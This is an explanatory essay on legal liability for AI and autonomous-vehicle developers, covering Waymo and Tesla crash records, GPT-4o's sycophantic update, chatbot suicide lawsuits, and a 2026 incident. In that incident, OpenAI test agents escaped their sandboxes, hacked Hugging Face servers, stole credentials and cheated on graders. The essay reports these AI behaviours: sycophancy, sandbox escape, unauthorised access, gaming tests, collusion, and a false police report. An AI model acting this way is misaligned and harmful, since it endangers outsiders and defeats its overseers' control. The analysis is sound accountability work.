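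The IIHS, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference using another method. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, who had 4.06. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

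Both comparisons cover a limited kind of driving, without freeways or much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the whole difference, though, since Waymo also has a much lower rate of crashes that injure pedestrians.

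Waymo's comparison leaves out all driving with a human behind the wheel, and therefore much of its testing. This is the more important gap for judging a developer. The comparison also averages over every version of the software since driverless service began, with recent versions counting most because they have driven most of the miles. The comparison is good evidence that the cars are safe now, but it can't show how much harm Waymo caused while developing them.

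### The Autopilot verdict

Tesla instead sold driver assistance to customers and improved it while they used it. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

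In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

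The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. It objects to the size of the punitive damages and to any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The decision could therefore affect how far ahead of its competitors a developer has to be on safety.

Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* notes that Tesla had greatly improved its technology since the crash. The improvement didn't help Tesla at trial, because the jury had to judge the car that McGee was driving in 2019. By RAND's reasoning, early Autopilot users helped make later cars safer, so their crashes were part of the harm that progress required. A court deciding a product case can't credit Tesla for people whom later versions may have saved.

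### Permits and compulsory crash reports

A regulator can respond to a developer's record as that record builds up. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and operating a service for the public, and a company also needs the utilities commission's permission to carry paying passengers. Each step exposes more people to the cars, much as each phase of a drug trial exposes more people to the drug, and the state can reverse any step. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company could still test with safety drivers. This power is more useful than a ban because the company can keep learning under tighter control.

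Arizona had no comparable check when Herzberg died. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit an application before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review each application. It also recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, and judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

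Regulators need to know about crashes to judge a company's running record. California has required reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA has required them nationally since 2021. These rules apply to test cars as well as commercial services, so they cover harm that product liability usually misses. At first they also required reports of trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records. After they removed events such as those on private land, 736 were left, of which 159 were serious enough that a person might have called the police. NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025.

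Crash counts are also of limited use without mileage, which companies don't have to report nationally. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have been worth reporting to the police, and Waymo had 64. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate, but Cruise didn't, so the data don't show which company's cars were safer. A regulator of AI agents would have the same problem if developers reported break-ins but not how many tests they had run.

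Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that regulators should look at data from millions of miles and not overreact to an isolated incident. Cruise could have made that argument, since days before the San Francisco crash it had published figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, but it still lost its permits. Its concealment also made those figures harder to trust, because they depended on Cruise reporting its crashes fully.

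Waymo's good safety record hasn't exempted it from scrutiny. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. So far, a good record has helped companies get permission for their next steps, but they have still been held responsible for people they have already hurt.

Waymo's record also cannot make up for Uber's in a judgment of either company. RAND's totals cover the whole country, so they can include both Herzberg's death and the lives saved by any company's safer cars. But Uber gave up its self-driving unit before it had a safe system that could be weighed against that death.

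## ChatGPT and Character.AI, improved while the public used them

California could take away Cruise's permits, but OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT or change it afterwards. OpenAI releases a model, watches how people use it and corrects the faults that appear, a form of staged deployment it calls iterative deployment.

### OpenAI's argument for learning from use

OpenAI makes the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025. It once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all cognitive work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer that expects a jump should practice by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need, which is why OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. The developer can learn from each one how to make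 the next one safe, because real use exposes faults and misuse that laboratory tests miss. Small steps also give society time to adapt.

Improving a model while the public uses it only works if lessons from one model carry over to the next, and OpenAI describes such lessons as "useful but not definitive". The developer also has to notice harm and be able to correct it, and each version has to do little enough harm that the benefits and lessons are worth it. OpenAI accepts that a future model might not meet this last condition, and says it might then limit the model to trusted users or release tools the model had built instead of the model.

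Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post shifts the burden of proof towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also disputed the post's account of the history, since OpenAI went on to release GPT-2 in stages and learned from each one. A developer can therefore accept the case for learning from use and still release a model to a small group first.

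According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use that year of a model built for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It counts this as support for iterative deployment, but it learned these lessons without releasing the model to the public.

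Critics also object that iterative deployment makes users into test subjects without their consent. ChatGPT users accept its terms of use, but nobody explains the risks of each new version to them, as researchers must in a drug trial. OpenAI also tries new versions on a small share of users before a full release. After one bad update, someone in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a chance to review and decline updates. Even that wouldn't protect the people a user might hurt after a conversation.

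### GPT-4o from release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In its safety report on the model, published that August, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers had looked for faults. It also said that some early testers had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and that the company meant to study emotional reliance further. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks within a week, in time for the launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners.

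By the following spring, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before the update.

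| Test before release | What it looked at | The April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good results |
| Conversations with expert staff | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious use, but also answers about suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
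| Trial on a small number of users | Whether they liked the new version | They did |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but the results from users were good, and OpenAI released it.

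OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy before the public exposed it in the update. The company said that real use helps to reveal subtle problems, and that it hadn't fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But its published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, though their work wasn't yet part of the checks before release.

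Some faults are too rare for a small trial to catch. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial on 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of harming none of them. Releasing the update to 500 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week at the time, would harm about 5,000. This supports OpenAI's claim that some problems appear only in wide use. But OpenAI's trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

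OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and, "in some cases", try new versions on volunteers first. Using volunteers would partly answer the objection about consent, but only in those cases.

Later models did better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. In October it reported that mental health experts had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If harm per user had also fallen by 52%, total harm would have fallen by only about 23%, because ChatGPT had grown from 500 million to about 800 million weekly users by then (0.48 × 1.6 = 0.77).

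GPT-4o was hard to withdraw because some users had become attached to it. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Anyone who now applies the final-safety standard to ChatGPT would judge GPT-4o's successors, but many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are about GPT-4o itself.

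### Lawsuits by families and users

The first major ruling on chatbot harm came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google. Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims to go ahead but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally caused emotional distress. Conway wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and Futurism quotes her as writing that the companies "fail to articulate" why it should count as speech.

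Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that Conway rejected a blanket argument that software can't be a product. But she treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in its conversations. This partly avoids having to decide whether a harmful answer is a product or information.

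Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so Garcia didn't yet have to prove her allegations. She never had to, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case ended in October. The ruling remains useful to other claimants, but no jury decided whether the chatbot her son used was defective.

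The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed seven more suits, all blaming GPT-4o. Four concern suicides. The other three claimants say ChatGPT drew them into delusions, and the alleged harms include involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt.

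These cases don't depend on the update OpenAI withdrew. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update came out, and Zane Shamblin, whose family brought one of the seven suits, died about three months after OpenAI withdrew it. If the families are right, the version OpenAI restored, which it described as more balanced, was also dangerous.

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of the cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Others have followed, including a case Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October over the death of a 15-year-old.

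A federal lawsuit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a user who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was too similar to one in state court, but in April 2026 a judge refused to pause or dismiss the federal case, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge didn't rule on whether the allegations were true.

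### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and released it carelessly, contributing to suicides and mass shootings. It accuses them of deceptive business practices and creating a public nuisance, and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable.

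Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main allegation is also that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states further allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California sued over that kind of testing in November.

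In a deception case, the court compares a company's public statements with what it knew, which is a different test from either standard. Florida's complaint lists OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" among its allegedly misleading marketing. That claim comes from the same post that defends iterative deployment. A developer that learns about faults from the public has a particular reason to be careful about such claims, because it expects to find some faults after release. If it tells parents that the product is safe, it may be promising more than its method can deliver.

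### Rushed tests and later safeguards

The families use the history of GPT-4o's development to argue that OpenAI was careless. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. This allegation mainly supports a negligence claim, because a product liability claim still requires a defect in the chatbot. Longer tests for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons might not have revealed anything about conversations with a suicidal teenager.

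Ignored warnings can be stronger evidence because they show what a company knew. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI had released its chatbot recklessly despite known dangers. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reported that employees had worried about the chatbot's effect on children. The eight states allege that whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI gave the company reason to know about the dangers, but that it kept releasing models without enough testing. OpenAI's account of the April update would be useful to anyone injured by that version, because the company admits there that it released the update despite its testers' doubts.

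OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. His parents could reply that a product for the general public should account for foreseeable misuse, especially by a teenager in distress.

Both companies also point to safeguards they added later. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that when the eight states sued, OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025 and said this set "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety".

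These safeguards affect the states' lawsuits more than the families'. A state that wants a court to change how a chatbot works has a weaker case if the developer has already made the change. But a family seeking damages is suing over the version their relative used. In a California product liability case, a later safeguard could even help the family show that a safer design was possible.

Adding a safeguard can also cause harm. Lawyers for families suing Character.AI told Fortune that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on its chatbots could hurt them. A drug company might reduce a patient's dose gradually for the same reason.

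John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues against strict liability in these cases. JURIST quotes his warning that courts see the harm in a case but can't weigh all of an AI system's effects, so they could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument is somewhat persuasive because a chatbot may talk some people out of suicide, and those people are much less likely to appear in a lawsuit.

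In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people. This figure can't settle the argument because it doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. If ChatGPT helped far more people than it harmed, that would be a reason to keep it available, but a court could still make OpenAI compensate the families of those it harmed.

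### When the developer runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy usually halts private lawsuits against a company, and injured users then have to claim a share of whatever money is left.

The sales of Character.ai's assets may not raise much money. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that, in an auction held in early December, Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the chatbot service and its models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) says $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's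 intellectual property. Together, the bids are less than a quarter of the $243 million that the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay over one crash. A court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

Injured users are also paid only after lenders with security over the company's assets, and then the costs of the bankruptcy, have been paid. Suppose these take $45 million of the $52 million, leaving $7 million for the remaining creditors, including injured users. If those creditors are owed $70 million, they would get 10 cents on the dollar.

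They probably couldn't make up the difference by suing the buyer. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Some may have a claim against another company with more money. Garcia, for example, also sued Google, which joined the settlement. A user with no such claim would depend on Character.AI's remaining assets or any insurance it had.

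State attorneys general have objected to the sale for a different reason. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its models. The judge was set to overrule the states' objections to the auction rules in early November, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). On 20 November, the states asked that the sale exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it.

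Regulators have gone further before. Jones points out that the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data from children under 13. Such an order stops a developer from keeping what it gained through earlier wrongdoing, even if the developer has no money for damages. But the order could leave less money for injured users, because the models are part of what the buyer is paying for.

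The accounts and data of users under 18 won't transfer to Smirks and Pangs. If the sale goes through, the buyer will own a chatbot service that is probably safer for children than the one Garcia's son used, and the unpaid claims of people injured earlier will stay with the old company.

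## OpenAI's test models and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

People suing over ChatGPT and Character.AI blame chatbots that were already on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, which never planned to release the one that did most of the damage. Because product liability probably doesn't cover such a test, the lawsuits that followed the break-in rely on other laws, which apply to how a company tests its models as well as to what it sells.

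### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Many copies of the models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet. On 8 July some of the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report dates their break-in there to 11–13 July.

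The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system, and copied some private data into public datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. California puts the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first public statement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers weren't affected.

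The cost of the break-in is hard to estimate. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace its credentials and deal with the loss of private data. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences against future cyberattacks, but that figure is not an estimate of the company's loss. The incident was also partly a near miss. With administrator access to Hugging Face's systems, the agents might have been able to tamper with models that other companies download.

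GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, but with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. Someone who judged OpenAI by the system its customers use would therefore be judging something far safer than what attacked Hugging Face.

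### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were getting out of hand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff linked the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
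| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal software service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet by a new route | Nothing until the alert of 19 July |

OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a quicker response.

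After the break-in, OpenAI adopted something close to a stopping rule. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so if it had been rated that severe, staff would have been expected to pause the test two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Stopping the tests wouldn't have been enough without a good rule for restarting them. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July but resumed them after about two days, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to resume, whereas a drug company whose trial is on clinical hold needs the FDA's. In August, attorneys general from fifteen states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them in a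 controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General, who led the group. The letter didn't compel OpenAI to stop. Alabama then opened an investigation, and in September Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

### Two accounts of the discovery

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice the hacking until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

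The technical report explains part of the difference. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents misusing credentials inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies compared evidence and worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

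On this account, OpenAI found its agents' misbehaviour by itself but needed Hugging Face's help to connect the agents to the attack. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, stopped it and told the public.

Claiming to have noticed early may not help OpenAI in court, because the more its staff knew on 27 June about what the agents were doing, the harder it is for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the events of July.

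### Whether the test had to be dangerous

OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they will need on release. It switches off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because otherwise it would be measuring the filters as well as the model. Testing without the filters makes sense by the final-safety standard, since a developer that underestimates its model may release it with weak safeguards. By the cumulative-harm standard, any break-in during the test counts against the developer, however much the developer learns from the test.

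But a developer can leave some safeguards on without distorting the test. Filters and instructions change what the model does, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the model until somebody acts on an alert. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. Even so, it suggests that OpenAI could have got the same measurements with much less risk to outsiders.

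The choice of tasks also made trouble more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. Leaving out the unsolved tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to stop, might have removed much of their reason to look for answers elsewhere.

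The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the required answer, which they had got by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face added nothing to the measurement of hacking ability that OpenAI had set out to make.

OpenAI learned other things from the break-in, such as how readily its agents would cooperate without permission and adopt one another's goals. It says it is using these lessons to train its next models. If that works, customers will get safer products partly because Hugging Face was attacked. But OpenAI could have learned much of this from the agents' behaviour in May and June, when they had done far less damage.

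The purpose of the test is also a weaker justification for testing the research model than for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release the research model to customers, so it didn't need to choose customer safeguards for it. OpenAI could still have learned something about later models from the results, but the benefit to the public was less direct.

### LASST's case and the meaning of "knowingly"

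Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-crime law. That law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access.

The owner of a hacked computer can sue directly under the computer-crime law, but LASST doesn't own any of Hugging Face's computers. It is therefore suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, whose ban on "unlawful" business practices lets a plaintiff sue over a practice that breaks another law. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources because of the incident, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 in a medical association's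 case against an insurer.

The word "knowingly" is probably LASST's biggest difficulty. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is illegal only if you do it knowingly, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. LASST argues that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access, either with actual knowledge or through wilful blindness.

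Some evidence supports the first argument, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that its use of a leaked Hugging Face credential was "arguably unauthorized". But a court would have to decide whether software can know something in the legal sense, and whether its knowledge counts as the company's.

The second argument avoids that problem but needs evidence of wilful blindness, meaning that people deliberately avoided the truth. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and repaired the service in July, which seems more like bad judgment than deliberate avoidance. Knowing that agents were misusing an internal service is also different from knowing that they would attack another company. LASST could reply that OpenAI chose not to run its best monitors on a test of hacking ability.

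OpenAI can't avoid liability just by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Section 1714.46, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblymember Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), gave chatbots that coax children into self-harm as a reason for the law. But the quoted wording doesn't require a sale or a release, so the law can also apply to an internal test.

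The section doesn't create a right to sue, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else in part. OpenAI could therefore accept responsibility for its agents in principle and still argue that nobody could have predicted what they did. This argument has some force, since the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI knew in June that agents working on ExploitGym were attacking its own systems, so an attack on somebody else's was not a remote possibility.

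### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition.

A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Polluting a river is a traditional example. California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company doesn't interfere with a public right, which makes the other incidents in the complaint important. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these include cases involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a repository of Ruby software and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says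 some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

The unfair competition claim is largely about deception, like the claims that Florida and eight other states have made over ChatGPT. California says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests, which is useful evidence for the state, although other security tools were running and raised alerts.

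| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, unfair competition based partly on computer crime | OpenAI knowingly caused access without permission, and LASST lost money or property | An injunction, which is a court order to stop |
| California, public nuisance | The tests unreasonably interfere with rights shared by the public | An order to remove the danger |
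| California, unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading | An injunction, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

Nobody has to prove that a product was defective, or that it ever reached a customer, because all three claims are about OpenAI's conduct.

But the claims would do little for the people harmed. An injunction wouldn't compensate them, and the penalties would go to public authorities. Restitution returns money or property that a company obtained improperly, so it wouldn't cover the cost of repairing Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face would have to sue to recover that cost, either under the computer-crime law, where it would face the same problem of proving knowledge, or in negligence, which rarely covers purely financial loss.

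The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted a misleading statement once for every Californian who saw it, and a million people did, the maximum would be $5 billion. Making OpenAI surrender profits would also be a problem, because it never sold the research model. The state might have to show that careless testing helped OpenAI develop its other models faster or more cheaply.

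Whether a judge grants an injunction depends mainly on what OpenAI is likely to do next. OpenAI can point to its tighter isolation and monitoring, and to its decision in August to keep its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. As with the safeguards added to chatbots, these changes could persuade a judge that an order was unnecessary. The judge would be considering the expected harm of future tests, which is different from both the safety of the final system and the harm done so far.

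### Whether OpenAI was singled out

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone also quotes OpenAI as saying it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

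Other developers have had similar accidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident too. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies.

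Other developers face a lawsuit too. Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought an unfair competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from more than one of these companies, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers in the case.

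Showing that other companies have the same problem doesn't do much to defend OpenAI against California's claims. It would matter more in a negligence case, although a widespread problem also makes the harm easier to foresee. But OpenAI's complaint about fairness is a good reason to ask whether its record is worse than its competitors'.

### Comparing incident counts

OpenAI has more than 80 incidents, Anthropic has four, and Google and Meta have even fewer reported victims. The companies haven't counted the same thing, so these figures don't show that OpenAI is the most dangerous developer. An agent might escape OpenAI's control without leaving its network, while Anthropic's four incidents all involved outside systems. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* uses an even broader description. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other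 possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, 41 compromised servers or about 700 misbehaving agents.

The causes differ too. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation but mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes before they could attack anyone. Both kinds of accident harm outsiders, but the OpenAI incident is stronger evidence that a model will work around its restrictions.

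A fair comparison should also account for how much testing each company does. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. At the escape rate it found there, OpenAI's agents would have needed about 3.8 million runs to produce 80 incidents. OpenAI's rate would be lower than Anthropic's if it did more runs than that, and higher if it did fewer.

Even that comparison would depend on which runs to include. Anthropic's four incidents come to about one in 120 million if all the transcripts in its wider search are counted. That rate looks roughly 2,500 times better than the rate from the first search, although the wider search provided no new evidence that Anthropic's tests were safe. Many of the extra transcripts may have come from work with little chance of causing a break-in. A developer could improve its rate in the same way by running many harmless tests.

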